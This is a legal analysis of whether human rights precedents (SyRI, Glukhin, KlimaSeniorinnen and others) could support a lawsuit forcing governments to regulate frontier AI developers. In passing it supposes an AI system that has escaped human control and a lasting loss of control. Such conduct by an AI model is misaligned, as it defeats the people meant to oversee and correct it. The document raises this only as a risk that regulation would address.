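An advisory opinion can lead to binding rulings. Hernández López recounts that in *Lhaka Honhat v. Argentina* (2020) the court for the first time held a state responsible for violating the right to a healthy environment, which the court had described in its 2017 opinion. In *La Oroya v. Peru* (2023) it held Peru responsible for failing to supervise metalworks that had polluted the air, water and soil.

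A bigger obstacle for AI lawsuits is that no leading frontier developer has its headquarters in a state that has joined the American Convention. The United States signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, and Canada never signed. People can petition the Inter-American Commission against the United States under the American Declaration of 1948, as the Inuit did over global warming. But the Commission can only make recommendations, and the US government does not consider the Declaration binding.

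Someone in Brazil or Mexico could instead demand rules for foreign companies that offer their models there. The government could keep an untested model off the local market but could not stop anyone from training one in California.

Any OAS member could also ask the court for an opinion on AI, without the UN General Assembly vote that a request to the International Court of Justice would need. The court took 20 months to adopt the first opinion and almost 29 to adopt the second. Both times the judges reworded the questions, so a government that asked about frontier AI might not get an answer to the question it asked.

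## Using rulings on government algorithms, such as SyRI

Unlike the climate and environmental rulings, the SyRI ruling concerned a computer system. On 5 February 2020, the Hague District Court set aside the law behind this government algorithm, relying on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, one of the two articles on which Urgenda had won its climate case. The ruling is useful to the association in the example claim because the judges assessed software that nobody outside the government could inspect. But the software was the government's own, so the ruling is an awkward precedent for a claim about private developers.

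### How SyRI worked

SyRI, short for *Systeem Risico Indicatie* (risk indication system), searched official records for people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud or breaking labour law. It got its legal basis in 2014, after about a decade of less formal experiments. In one experiment, officials used water companies' consumption figures to check the living arrangements of welfare recipients in 65 municipalities.

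According to The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), a search went as follows:

1. Two or more public bodies, such as a municipality and the tax authority, asked the social affairs minister to run SyRI for a particular project.
2. They handed over their files to a foundation that processes data for municipalities. The foundation merged the files and replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes.
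3. It then checked the coded records against a risk model. Each warning sign earned points, with more points for less probable signs, and a score above a fixed threshold produced a potential hit.
4. The foundation decoded the hits and sent them to analysts at the ministry's inspectorate, who weeded out false ones.
5. The minister sent the participating bodies a risk report on each person who seemed worth investigating. Police and prosecutors could ask for the reports too.

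The government gave parliament a few examples of warning signs, such as a bank balance that had risen sharply within a year, but kept the actual list secret. The law allowed the use of 17 categories of data, including people's work, fines, taxes, property, housing, education, pensions, debts and benefits. The judges found it hard to imagine any personal data that fell outside these categories.

The government started five SyRI projects from 2015, including two in Rotterdam neighbourhoods, one in Capelle aan den IJssel and one in Haarlem. At the hearing it confirmed that it had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts.

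### Who sued

The claimants were the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists, two civil rights and privacy groups, an umbrella organisation of psychotherapy practices, a national council of welfare clients and two writers. A trade union federation joined them. The court ruled that the council could not sue because it had no legal personality, and that the writers could not because they failed to show a concrete link between SyRI and their own lives. The other four claimants could sue for the interests of others, as Urgenda had, and they won without identifying anyone whom SyRI had wrongly flagged.

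Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, had warned the court in a written brief that SyRI threatened the rights of the poorest in particular. He called the judgment a "clear victory" for people worried about digital welfare systems, according to the American Society of International Law.

### Why the law failed

Both sides agreed that SyRI interfered with private life, so the state had to justify it. Under Article 8, an interference must have a basis in law, serve a legitimate aim and be necessary in a democratic society. To be necessary, it must meet a pressing social need and strike a fair balance between the public interest and the individual's rights.

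The state won on the questions of aim and need. It put social security fraud at €153 million and welfare fraud at €500 million to €1 billion, figures the claimants did not contest. The judges agreed that governments should use new technology against fraud and did not require proof in advance that SyRI would work.

The state lost on the fair-balance test, largely because it kept details of SyRI secret. The claimants described SyRI as a dragnet that used self-learning software. The state replied that it was a simple decision tree that compared existing records, but refused to disclose the risk model in case people adjusted their behaviour to it. The court said it therefore could not check the state's description. It assumed for its ruling that SyRI did not yet use self-learning methods, but noted that the law allowed them.

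The secrecy also made it impossible to rule out discrimination. With so much data, and risk profiles applied only in problem districts, SyRI could inadvertently have treated poverty or an immigrant background as a sign of fraud. The state said its analysts checked for errors, but the court found this insufficient because nobody knew how they made the final selection. The ministry could keep a risk report for two years, but the law did not require officials to tell the people concerned, which made it hard for them to defend themselves.

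The law also lacked independent oversight. Each public body decided for itself whether a project needed its data, and no outsider reviewed the project as a whole before it began. A national steering group advised the minister, but its advice was not binding and its members had an interest in catching fraud. The government had not done a separate data protection assessment for each project, even though there had been only five projects.

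The judges objected to keeping the risk model secret without "further legal safeguards to compensate" for the secrecy, but they did not say that the model had to be public. This suggests that they might have upheld the law if it had provided for a strong independent reviewer.

### What the court did not decide

After finding no fair balance, the Hague District Court did not decide whether the law was clear enough to authorise the interference, whether risk reports were automated decisions forbidden by EU data protection law, or whether SyRI violated the rights to a fair hearing and an effective remedy. It declined to order the state to disclose the risk models or destroy the data it had collected. It also left in place a more general power for public bodies to exchange data.

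The government did not appeal, so no higher court ever tested this reasoning, and even other Dutch courts do not have to follow it.

### The responsibility of a pioneer

The SyRI court took one of its main ideas, that a pioneer in new technology has a special responsibility, from *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), a case about police keeping the DNA of unconvicted people. The British government had argued that it led the world in using DNA against crime, and that other countries, which had stricter rules, had less developed databases. The Strasbourg court replied that Britain's claim to be a pioneer gave it a special responsibility.

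The Hague judges acknowledged that the Netherlands did not claim to be a pioneer and that storing DNA was different from using SyRI. They still applied the idea of a special responsibility, because the technology was developing quickly and people could not easily tell how a system like SyRI affected them. On this reading, any state that uses a powerful new technology on its population bears that responsibility, whether or not it claims to be a pioneer.

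The association could use the original version against British ministers who praise the UK's lead in AI but say the UK should wait for other countries to regulate. The association would still have to persuade a judge to extend the idea to technology that a company develops.

The sentence opens the European Court of Human Rights' *Background paper for the Judicial Seminar 2025* (2024), which is about AI and algorithms. The court's registry, which wrote the paper, evidently thinks the sentence matters for AI, but it states that the paper does not bind the judges or anticipate their decisions.

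### Facial recognition in Moscow

In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of an arrested activist. Police found pictures of him on Telegram, identified him within two days and arrested him in the metro a week after his protest. A court fined him 20,000 roubles, about €283, for not giving notice of a demonstration. He said the police had told him that they found him using facial recognition cameras.

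In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the applicant could not prove that police had used facial recognition to identify him, because Russian law did not require them to record its use. The European Court of Human Rights accepted his account anyway. Nobody had offered another explanation for how police identified him so quickly, and the Russian government had not answered the court's specific question. The government had also cited a decree on metro cameras as its legal basis, which the court read as an implicit admission. A British government would probably defend itself more carefully, but the judgment shows that a state cannot always defeat a claim by keeping no records.

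The court held that facial recognition requires detailed rules and strong safeguards, and that live facial recognition, which picks people out as they pass a camera, needs the highest level of justification. Using facial recognition to identify and arrest Glukhin, a peaceful protester, violated his right to private life. His arrest and conviction for failing to give notice of his protest also violated his freedom of expression. The judges expressly did not decide whether the technology is justified in general. Cocito (2024) notes in *Glukhin v. Russia* that the judges considered the technology highly intrusive but not incompatible with fundamental rights as such.

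A limited search found no Strasbourg ruling from 2025 or 2026 that develops the law on AI. In its guidance, the Council of Europe describes AI cases as ones the court is expected to decide.

### The gap between using AI and failing to regulate it

In both *SyRI* and *Glukhin*, public officials ran the system and used it to process real people's data. Once the judges found an interference with private life, the state had to justify it, and every gap in its explanation weakened its case. The British government, however, does not build frontier models, and in the example claim the association must prove that a danger exists and that the state has a duty to protect people from it before the government has to explain anything.

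The association also wants the court to order new rules, whereas the Hague court only had to set aside a law that parliament had passed.

### A German duty to protect private computers

A German case narrows the gap a little. The police law of the state of Baden-Württemberg let officers read a suspect's messages by secretly installing software on the suspect's device. One way to do this is through a zero-day vulnerability, a flaw in the device's software that its developer does not know about. Several individuals and organisations complained that the law gave the police a reason to keep such flaws secret, which left everyone else's devices open to criminals.

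The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 8 June 2021* (2021) recognised a protective duty covering private IT systems. People now depend on these systems to exercise their freedoms and can hardly avoid the risks by not using them, so the state must help protect the systems from attacks by third parties. This general duty becomes a specific one when:

- the flaw could cause great damage,
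- the people affected cannot protect themselves, and
- a public authority knows about the flaw.

Under this duty, the police may still exploit flaws, but the law must require them to weigh the risks each time and report the flaw to the developer unless the interest in keeping it open is greater.

Of these courts' rulings, this one is probably the closest to the subject of the example claim, because the attackers were private and the harm had not yet happened. The complainants did not have to show that they were in more danger than anyone else who uses a computer. The judges also cited their earlier case law on life and physical integrity when they explained how a general duty becomes a specific one, so the reasoning may apply beyond computers.

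The first two conditions fit an AI model that could help criminals break into hospitals or banks, but the third fits less well. The UK's AI Security Institute might discover a dangerous ability while testing a model, which would give the government specific knowledge. But the German duty arose because the authorities knew of a flaw and the developer did not, and an AI developer will often know at least as much as the institute. The complainants also did not argue that the police had to look for flaws. If only knowledge triggered the duty, a government could avoid it by not testing models, so the association would also have to rely on the duty to seek out information, which the International Court of Justice described in 2025.

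The court dismissed the complaint as inadmissible because the complainants had not addressed all the existing rules that might already protect people, including data protection assessments, a new cybersecurity law and a reporting standard for public bodies. They should also have gone to the administrative courts first. An association that challenges a lack of AI rules would likewise have to explain why product safety, data protection and cybersecurity law are not enough. *Strengthening Digital Security Through Robust Vulnerability Management*, a page by the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, the civil rights group behind the complaint, presents the decision as a win despite the formal defeat, but adds that Germany has yet to introduce the required protections.

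### What the Council of Europe expects of governments

The Council of Europe's *Handbook on Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) deals with private developers directly. It concludes that states must protect people through mandatory human rights checks by companies, effective regulation and oversight "throughout the AI lifecycle". The handbook defines this lifecycle to include design, development and testing, so the duty would begin before a model's release.

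The association would quote that conclusion early and repeatedly, but the conclusion has modest legal weight. The handbook cites no judgment to support it, and the cases it lists on positive obligations concern matters such as pollution, private hospitals and safety at work. The handbook is mainly meant to help officials apply human rights standards to the use of AI in areas such as policing and welfare, and it disclaims any prediction of how future cases will end. The Council of Europe's AI convention, a separate treaty, would bind states that ratify it.

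A 2020 recommendation by the Committee of Ministers, in which the governments of all member states are represented, may carry more weight. According to a summary by the registry of the European Court of Human Rights, the Committee asked governments to ensure, through regulation and supervision, that private developers of algorithms obey the law and respect human rights. The recommendation covers effects on the population at large as well as on individuals. Under the common-ground method that the Dutch courts used in *Urgenda*, a non-binding text like this can help courts interpret the Convention. The recommendation would support a duty to have some rules for AI developers, but it is too general for a judge to work out from it what those rules should contain.

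### Judging a system that nobody can see into

The Hague District Court ruled on SyRI without learning how its risk model worked. It examined the law governing the model, asking who could check it, whom officials had to inform and who decided whether a project was justified. A British judge could likewise examine the rules on frontier AI without having to understand how a language model works, and would find that the government's testers depend on companies' cooperation.

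The SyRI ruling helps the association's demand for outside testing, which *Urgenda* supports only weakly. The Hague court distrusted an arrangement that let bodies with a stake in the result assess their own projects. Developers who assess their own models have a similar conflict of interest, and independent testing would let them keep trade secrets while somebody else checks their claims.

The point about secrecy needs more adjustment to fit frontier AI. In *SyRI* and *Glukhin* the state was withholding its own information, so the courts could fairly hold its silence against it. Companies hold most of the information about frontier models, and the British government might truthfully say that it does not have it. A judge could blame the government for its ignorance only if it had a duty to find out. If it had that duty, the companies' secrecy would be a good argument for a legal power to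 inspect models.

Neither ruling helps much with proving a future catastrophe. The Hague court did not find that SyRI had discriminated against anyone. A plausible risk of bias was enough because the state admitted the interference and had to justify it. The association has no such admission to rely on. It would need expert evidence that a model could likely help to kill thousands of people, because the lack of outside examination does not make this likely.

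## Establishing who may sue, under KlimaSeniorinnen

An association with a good legal ground still needs standing, which is hard to establish when a danger threatens everybody, because courts usually ask what sets the claimant apart from other people. The European Court of Human Rights addressed this problem for climate change on 9 April 2024, in *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland*. It granted standing to an association of older women but denied it to four of the association's members.

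### The women and the Swiss courts

Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz, roughly "Senior Women for Climate Protection Switzerland", is a non-profit association with more than 2,000 members, whose average age is 73. It argued that heatwaves are especially dangerous for older women, who accounted for nearly 90 per cent of Swiss heat deaths in August 2018, according to its figures.

The four members also complained in their own names. Ruth Schaub, born in 1931, wore a pacemaker and had collapsed in her doctor's waiting room on a hot day in 2015. She died during the proceedings. Marie-Eve Volkoff Peschon had heart and circulation problems and spent heatwaves indoors with the blinds down. Bruna Molinari had asthma and chronic lung disease, and a medical certificate linked their worsening to heatwaves. Marie Budry had asthma and said that hot weather took away all her energy, but she had never seen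 a doctor about it.

In November 2016 the association and the women asked the Swiss government and several federal offices to cut emissions faster. They met three refusals:

- The environment department replied in April 2017 that they wanted general rules to reduce emissions worldwide, which did not concern their own legal position.
- The Federal Administrative Court held in 2018 that climate change affects everybody in some way, including small children, farmers and ski resorts, so women over 75 were not a special case.
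- The Federal Supreme Court held in 2020 that there was still time to keep warming well below 2°C, so the state's inaction did not yet affect the women's rights intensely enough. It thought that they should pursue their aim through politics, and it never decided whether the association could sue.

A British judge could give an AI safety association any of these answers with hardly a word changed.

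The European Court of Human Rights ruled for the women's association. It found by sixteen votes to one that Switzerland had violated Article 8, and unanimously that Switzerland had violated Article 6, the right of access to a court, according to the court's press release, *Violations of the European Convention for failing to implement sufficient measures* (2024). The court found the Article 8 violation because Swiss climate laws had critical gaps, including no carbon budget or similar limit on national emissions, and because Switzerland had missed its earlier targets.

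### Why the court did not let everybody sue

The Convention does not allow an *actio popularis*, a claim brought purely in the public interest. An applicant must have victim status, which means that the alleged violation affects them personally. The court normally looks at violations that have already happened. It accepts a complaint about a future violation only in highly exceptional circumstances, and the applicant then needs convincing evidence, not just suspicion or conjecture, that the violation is likely to affect them personally.

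Climate change fits these rules badly because it affects everyone to some degree. If the court recognised too many people as victims, anyone could use the courts to change general policy, but if it recognised too few, even an obvious government failure might escape review. The people who will suffer most from warming also have the least say in today's decisions. In other fields the court has sometimes accepted complaints from people who belong to a class that a law puts at risk. It refused here because the class would include virtually everybody.

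In KlimaSeniorinnen, the court treated victim status and representation as separate questions. It set a strict test for individuals who claim to be victims and an easier one for associations that represent others.

### The test for individuals

An individual who complains that a state has done too little about climate change must show two things:

- a high intensity of exposure to its effects, so that the harm or the risk of harm to that person is significant, and
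- a pressing need for individual protection, because reasonable measures to reduce the harm are missing or inadequate.

The judges called this threshold "especially high". To decide whether an applicant meets it, they consider how likely, imminent, severe and long-lasting the harm would be, whether the risk is local or general, and what makes the applicant vulnerable.

All four women failed to establish standing. The judges accepted that older women are particularly vulnerable to heat and that heatwaves had made the applicants' lives worse. But they found that none of the women had a critical medical condition that Switzerland's protective measures or the women's own reasonable precautions could not relieve. In her statement, Budry described only what any older woman might feel in hot weather.

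### The test for associations

An association can complain on behalf of others if it:

1. is lawfully established in the country concerned, or has standing to act there,
2. has the dedicated purpose, in line with its statutes, of defending the human rights of its members or of other affected people in that country, and
3. is genuinely qualified and representative to act for people there who face specific threats to their lives, health or well-being, or are already suffering harm.

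The court also looks at whether the association is non-profit, what it does, who belongs to it and how openly it is run. The association does not have to show that any of its members would pass the test for individuals. KlimaSeniorinnen could therefore win a case about harm to older women even though the four women who applied as individuals failed to show that they were victims.

The judges made it easier for associations to sue than for individuals. They reasoned that climate cases are complex and expensive, and that joining an association may be the only way for people with little political influence to be heard. They also drew on the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives environmental organisations wide access to the courts.

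The majority insisted that this was not an *actio popularis*, because an association must act for people whose lives or health are at stake and cannot complain in the abstract about worsening living conditions. *Climate Protection Obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights* (Wewerinke-Singh, 2025) recounts that Tim Eicke, the British judge, thought the majority still risked letting in public-interest claims. He had a point, because KlimaSeniorinnen's statutes commit it to serving the general public and future generations as well as its members, and nobody it represented had to qualify as a victim. In practice, an association mostly has to show that it is serious and has a real connection to affected people. This test excludes a lone citizen with a grievance about policy, but it does not exclude many well-run campaigns.

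### How strictly the court applies the tests

On the same day, the court unanimously rejected *Carême v. France* (2024), a complaint from Damien Carême, a former mayor of Grande-Synthe, a town on the French Channel coast. He argued that France was doing too little about climate change and that his house was likely to flood by 2040. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, had let the town sue but not Carême himself, because nobody could know where he would be living by then.

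The Strasbourg judges agreed that the risk to Carême was hypothetical. He had also moved to Brussels after his election to the European Parliament, and his only concrete link with Grande-Synthe was a brother who lived there. The judges added that almost anyone could have good reason to feel anxious about the climate, so anxiety could not distinguish a victim from the rest of the population. Carême also could not complain on the town's behalf, because the court treats municipalities as part of the state. For the same reason, a city council could not take an AI case to Strasbourg.

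The court has kept to this line. Columbia Law School's *The ECtHR's Climate Jurisprudence in 2025* (2026) discusses five further rulings and reports that no individual had yet passed the test:

| Case | What the individuals complained of | Why they were not victims |
|---|---|---|
| *De Conto v. Italy and 32 others* | Severe anxiety after a destructive storm | Three medical certificates did not establish a link |
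| *Uricchio v. Italy and 31 others* | Allergies, rashes and breathing problems in hot weather, and nightmares after floods | No medical certificates |
| *Engels v. Germany* | A German climate statute that was still too weak after *Neubauer* | No critical condition that adaptation could not relieve |
| *Greenpeace Nordic v. Norway* | New oil and gas licences in the Barents Sea | No medical certificates, and adaptation was possible |
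| *Fliegenschnee v. Austria* | Austria's refusal to ban the sale of fossil fuels | No evidence of personal harm |

ECHR Blog (2025) concludes from *Fliegenschnee* that applicants need medical evidence of how badly warming affects them, in addition to general scientific evidence that emissions warm the climate and that warming endangers people. In its notice *Inadmissibility decision concerning Austria* (2025), the court mentioned crop losses from drought as another kind of harm that the applicants had failed to prove.

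Associations can also be denied standing. In *Greenpeace Nordic*, two environmental organisations lost but did get a ruling on the substance of their complaint. In *Fliegenschnee*, the judges denied standing to both the association and the individuals, which Verfassungsblog found questionable. Strasbourg Observers (2026) points out that the applicants filed before *KlimaSeniorinnen* was decided, so they could not argue their case with its new tests in mind. An AI safety association filing now would know those tests and be expected to address them.

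The first individual to qualify as a victim under *KlimaSeniorinnen* may be an Austrian whose multiple sclerosis gets worse in the heat. Verfassungsblog's *Key Implications of the Next ECHR Climate Case, Müllner v. Austria* (2026) says his complaint may be the next major test in Strasbourg. Two British men have brought a joint complaint with Friends of the Earth. One lost his home to coastal erosion, and the other has disabilities that make heat dangerous. Völkerrechtsblog's *Adaptation and Victim Status in ECtHR Climate Litigation* (2026) argues that both men could qualify, but warns that the threshold may become almost impossible to meet. The Austrian and British cases were still pending in July 2026. All three men can point to harm that has already begun, which nobody can do for an AI catastrophe.

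### The right to a serious hearing

Article 6 entitles people to have a court decide a genuine and serious dispute about their civil rights. National law must arguably recognise the right, and the outcome of the case must be directly decisive for it. The Swiss constitution protects life, which gave the association a right it could rely on. The Strasbourg judges interpreted "directly decisive" broadly for associations, accepting that it was enough for KlimaSeniorinnen to seek to correct official failures that affected its members' rights.

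The Swiss courts violated Article 6 because they never seriously considered the association's case. They did not decide whether it had standing, and they concluded, without properly examining the scientific evidence, that there was still time to limit warming. The association and its members had no other way to get a hearing. Wewerinke-Singh takes the KlimaSeniorinnen ruling to mean that Article 6 can override overly strict national standing rules.

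This finding would help an AI claimant whose case a judge dismisses because catastrophe is years away, but it covers less than it seems to. The European Court of Human Rights stated that nobody can use Article 6 to compel a parliament to pass a law. It held that most of KlimaSeniorinnen's requests, which were for new targets and legislation, fell outside the article. Only the complaint that Switzerland was not carrying out its existing climate law fell within it.

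In the example claim, the association mainly requests new rules, so a court could dismiss most of it without violating Article 6. The UK has no statute on frontier AI safety that the association could accuse it of neglecting. Article 6 therefore gives claimants less help against governments that have done less to regulate AI. In the Netherlands, the association could complain about weak enforcement of the EU AI Act, but the European Commission, not the Dutch government, supervises the developers of general-purpose models.

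A British association could try adding a narrower complaint about existing law. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, for example, requires employers to protect the public, as well as their staff, from the risks of their work. The association could argue that the safety regulator does not apply this duty to companies that train frontier models. A judge might find the argument artificial, but it would at least concern the enforcement of an existing law.

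The timing of the harm could also be a problem. The Strasbourg judges held that Article 6 can apply to a harm that is not strictly imminent, but they were referring to harms that are "real and highly probable (or virtually certain)" unless the state acts. Many experts would not describe an AI catastrophe that way, though some would.

### Individuals who fear an AI catastrophe

The Swiss women's individual claims failed partly because they could protect themselves from heat, for instance by staying indoors. An individual who sued the UK over frontier AI could more easily show a need for protection by the state, because nobody can take reasonable personal precautions against an AI system that has escaped human control.

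Exposure is the harder requirement, because the court designed the test to pick out some people from the rest of the population, and no one is more exposed to human extinction than anyone else. This is a problem even though the test's literal wording requires only that the risk to the applicant be significant, not greater than the risk to others, and death is as severe a harm as there is. No doctor could certify that an applicant was especially exposed, and a claim based on fear of AI would fail for the same reason as Carême's claim based on fear of flooding.

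Misuse of AI would threaten some people more than others. A cyberattack on a hospital is most dangerous to patients on life support, and an engineered disease is most dangerous to people with weak immune systems. These people could document their vulnerability, but they would also have to show that an attack was likely to reach them and that backup systems or medical care would not protect them. If they succeeded, their case would support rules against cyberattacks or biological weapons, but it would do little to support rules against loss of control.

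Someone already harmed by an AI incident would be in a much better position to sue, because the court said its strict test does not apply to complaints about a specific past loss. If criminals used a frontier model to shut down a hospital and a patient died, the patient's family could sue under the ordinary rules. But the case would be about what the state should have done to prevent that attack, and a judge could decide it without addressing extinction.

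### What the association would have to look like

An association is therefore the only realistic applicant, provided the court extends its standing rule for associations beyond climate change. It declined to do so for toxic waste in *Cannavacciuolo v. Italy* (2025).

The first condition is easy to meet because the association can register in the country it wants to sue. A campaign group based in California would do well to set up a British or Dutch body first.

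To meet the second condition, the association's statutes must be drafted carefully. Many AI safety organisations exist to do research or to benefit humanity in the long run, and neither is the same as defending the rights of people in the UK. The statutes should name that purpose, mention threats to life from advanced AI, and provide for legal action. They may also mention future generations, as KlimaSeniorinnen's do, but the association should not present itself mainly as their advocate. According to the court's press release, a state's legal duties under the Convention extend to people who are alive now and within its jurisdiction.

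Representing affected people is the hardest condition to meet. KlimaSeniorinnen's members belonged to a group that science had shown to be in particular danger. A group of computer scientists could explain the risks of AI well but would not obviously represent the people facing them. The association would do better with a broad membership across the country, including people especially exposed to misuse, such as patients who depend on hospital equipment. It could collect statements from them, as KlimaSeniorinnen did from members who had suffered in heatwaves. The court has set no minimum number of members. The association should also publish its accounts, since a government would certainly ask whether a rival AI company was paying for the case.

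Even then, the government would argue that a danger everyone faces is not a "specific threat" to any particular person. The association's best reply is that the court accepted climate change as a common concern of humankind and still let an association sue. But the judges in that case had evidence that climate change was already harming people.

### British, Dutch and German rules

The association must go through the national courts first, and their rules differ a good deal.

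In the UK, the Human Rights Act lets people rely on Convention rights only if they would count as victims before the Strasbourg court. The British government could argue that this excludes an association suing over frontier AI, because the Strasbourg court admitted KlimaSeniorinnen as a representative of others and not as a victim of the harm to their health. A judge might answer that Parliament passed the Act so that people could enforce their Convention rights at home, and that sending the association to Strasbourg for a hearing would make little sense. The association could avoid part of the problem by adding some of its most vulnerable members as claimants. An ordinary challenge to a government decision requires only a sufficient interest in the matter, but then the association could not base its case directly on Convention rights.

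Dutch law makes it easier for an association to sue. Article 3:305a of the Civil Code lets a foundation or association sue to protect similar interests of other people if its statutes cover those interests. Under *Urgenda*, these people can be the whole population, so the association would not need members in special danger. Since Parliament tightened the rules in 2020, an organisation must be sufficiently representative, have proper supervision and enough money, and have tried to negotiate a settlement. Judges can relax some of these requirements for a claim that pursues an ideal and seeks no damages, as the example claim does. The association should still write to the government before suing, as Urgenda did in 2012.

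Dutch judges may also prefer an organisation to individuals. In September 2024, The Hague District Court let Greenpeace sue over climate protection on the Caribbean island of Bonaire, but it did not let the residents who had joined the case sue.

German law is almost the reverse. Only people whom the alleged violation affects personally, presently and directly can bring a constitutional complaint. In *Neubauer* the Federal Constitutional Court held that someone can be personally affected even if nearly everyone else in the country is too. It therefore admitted the young people's complaints without requiring medical certificates. In Germany, an AI safety association could do little more than find individual complainants and pay their lawyers.

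## Carrying the Strasbourg climate rules over to another danger

The association in the example claim needs the rule from *KlimaSeniorinnen* that an association can act for threatened people even if none of them would qualify as a victim. The Strasbourg judges made that rule for climate change, which they said differed fundamentally from the environmental dangers they had dealt with before. This idea, climate exceptionalism, helped the Swiss women but may exclude claimants who face other dangers.

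### Why the judges treated climate change as special

The European Court of Human Rights' older environmental cases concerned particular sources of harm, such as a steelworks or a waste dump. The victims lived nearby, experts could usually trace the damage to its source, and the authorities could deal with it there. In paragraphs 410 to 422 of *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the court explained why climate change is different. Greenhouse gases come from countless sources, and the harm comes from their total. CO2 is not poisonous at ordinary concentrations. It does harm by warming the planet, which brings heatwaves and storms, and these lead to wildfires and floods. Nobody can predict exactly where or when they will happen. Most emissions come from basic activities such as heating, transport and farming, so a government cannot solve the problem by fixing one plant.

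The judges also relied on the fact that neither Switzerland nor the intervening governments disputed the IPCC's findings, and that states had promised in treaties to act. Future generations will bear a growing share of the harm but cannot take part in today's decisions, and the judges considered this an additional reason for courts to review those decisions. They concluded that it would be wrong simply to transfer the older case law, and that they needed an approach tailored to climate change.

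### How far frontier AI is like the climate

No court has compared the two dangers, so the ratings in the last column are only an assessment.

| Feature | Climate change | Frontier AI | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many sources | Nearly every household and business causes emissions | A few companies train the models, though many people could misuse them | Partly shared |
| Cumulative effect | The world's total emissions do the damage | One model could be enough | Absent |
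| No single local cause | Harm follows from a long chain of events across borders | Harm may cross borders too, but investigators might trace it to one model | Partly shared |
| No remedy at the source | Governments have to change whole economies | Governments can regulate the developers | Absent |
| Scientific consensus | No government in the case disputed the IPCC's findings | Experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is | Absent |
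| Treaty commitments | The UN climate convention and the Paris Agreement | No treaty sets a limit or target | Absent |
| Harm already under way | Heatwaves are killing people | There have been incidents but no catastrophe | Partly shared |
| Irreversibility | Some of the damage is permanent | Extinction or a lasting loss of control would be permanent | Shared |
| Diffuse victims | Everyone is at risk to some degree | Everyone is at risk to some degree | Shared |
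| Burden on future people | They will suffer more and cannot vote now | They may inherit systems that nobody can control, or never be born | Shared |

The lack of consensus about AI matters more than its single row in the table suggests. Because nobody disputed the climate science, the judges could accept as fact that climate change threatens people's rights and that states know this. In an AI case, they would have to decide on contested evidence whether a similar threat exists before they could consider special rules. The climate treaties also gave them aims that governments had chosen for themselves, which made it easier to answer the charge that judges were making policy.

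The climate reasoning fits AI well on the right to sue, where the association most needs it. When the judges explained why associations should be able to bring climate cases, they pointed to a common concern of humankind, the risk of irreversible harm, and people with little voice in today's decisions. The match on future people is slightly less close than it looks. Warming gets worse over generations, while many people who fear an AI catastrophe expect it within their own lifetimes. This shorter timescale helps the association because the Convention protects people alive now, but it weakens the argument that today's voters have little reason to care.

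The absence of some of these features would make an AI case easier. A government can identify and inspect the companies that train frontier models, at least if they are within its reach. The source of the danger is therefore more like a chemical plant, though the victims are more like those of climate change. The association will want to apply the older rules to the causes and the climate rules to the victims, and the government will argue that the two sets of rules cannot be combined this way.

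### The narrow reading and Judge Eicke

On the narrow reading, the special rules in *KlimaSeniorinnen* apply only to climate change. The wording supports this reading. The judges accepted lawsuits by associations "in this specific context" because of considerations specific to climate change, which they contrasted with more localised environmental problems. An AI safety association would then be in the same position as any campaign group before 2024, when the court normally held that only human beings could suffer the harm such groups complained about.

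Eicke cast the only vote against finding a violation of Article 8. He agreed with his colleagues about how dangerous and urgent climate change is, but thought they had created a new right rather than interpreting the Convention. The Convention contains no right to a healthy environment. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly had repeatedly proposed adding one, but the member states had not agreed. Eicke argued that judges cannot read into a treaty what its parties have deliberately left out. This argument is a little weaker for AI, because governments have not rejected a similar proposal about it, but its point about the limits of interpretation still applies.

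On standing, he stressed that the court had rarely accepted complaints about future harm. One exception he gave was for people facing deportation to a country where they might be tortured. He contrasted this with a 1995 decision on France's plan to resume nuclear tests in the Pacific. The European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened complaints for the court, held that the nineteen people who complained were not victims, even though they had supplied a series of scientific reports. A government defending an AI case would surely cite that decision, since it also concerned a dangerous technology, possible future harm and experts' warnings.

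Eicke's practical objections may be even more serious for AI. He noted that 21 specialists had reviewed an earlier Swiss report on emissions, and that the court has no comparable expertise. He also warned that by the time the court rules on laws, the state has often replaced them. The Swiss women applied to Strasbourg in November 2020 and won in April 2024. In a similar time, an AI claimant's evidence about what the best models can do would become badly out of date.

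Jonathan Sumption, a retired judge of the UK Supreme Court, made a related criticism in *The Times* in April 2024, calling the climate rulings the court's boldest intrusion yet into democratic politics. Anyone who thinks the court went too far on climate change has good reason to oppose extending the new rules to other dangers.

Yet Eicke's opinion contains one argument that an AI association could use. He accepted that the court might relax its standing rules if no individual could ever prove that they were a victim. He objected that the majority had not established this. It had turned the four women away for lack of evidence, which implied that someone with better evidence might succeed. With human extinction, it is hard to see how one person could have better evidence than another. Eicke's reasoning on standing is therefore somewhat more favourable to an AI claim than to the Swiss one.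 He would still have required a real and imminent risk to life, and would probably not have found one.

### The broad reading

On the broad reading, which also has support in the judgment, the court applied ordinary positive obligations to an unusually large danger. The judges recalled that Article 8 had long covered serious risks as well as actual harm, and that it could require states to regulate private industry. They set out the duties from their older environmental cases before adapting them to the climate. They also said that complaints about climate inaction fit best in an old category of cases, those about activities that by their nature can endanger life. The legal scholar Stefan Theil called the rulings "substantively orthodox" in the title of a 2024 blog post.

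The association rule also builds on a 2014 case about Valentin Câmpeanu, a vulnerable young man who had died in a Romanian psychiatric hospital. The court let an organisation complain on his behalf although he had never authorised it to. It said that "special considerations", a phrase not limited to the environment, could justify such an exception, and in *KlimaSeniorinnen* it treated climate change as another example.

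Much of the court's other support for the rule came from general environmental law. ClientEarth's *Victim or not* counts 52 mentions of the Aarhus Convention in the judgment. Sommardal (2025), in *A Landmark Judgment*, argues that it can therefore be artificial to ease standing only for climate cases. Her argument is persuasive for pollution but weaker for frontier AI, because the Aarhus Convention does not cover software and no similar treaty gives AI safety groups a role in enforcing the law.

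### A test case about toxic waste

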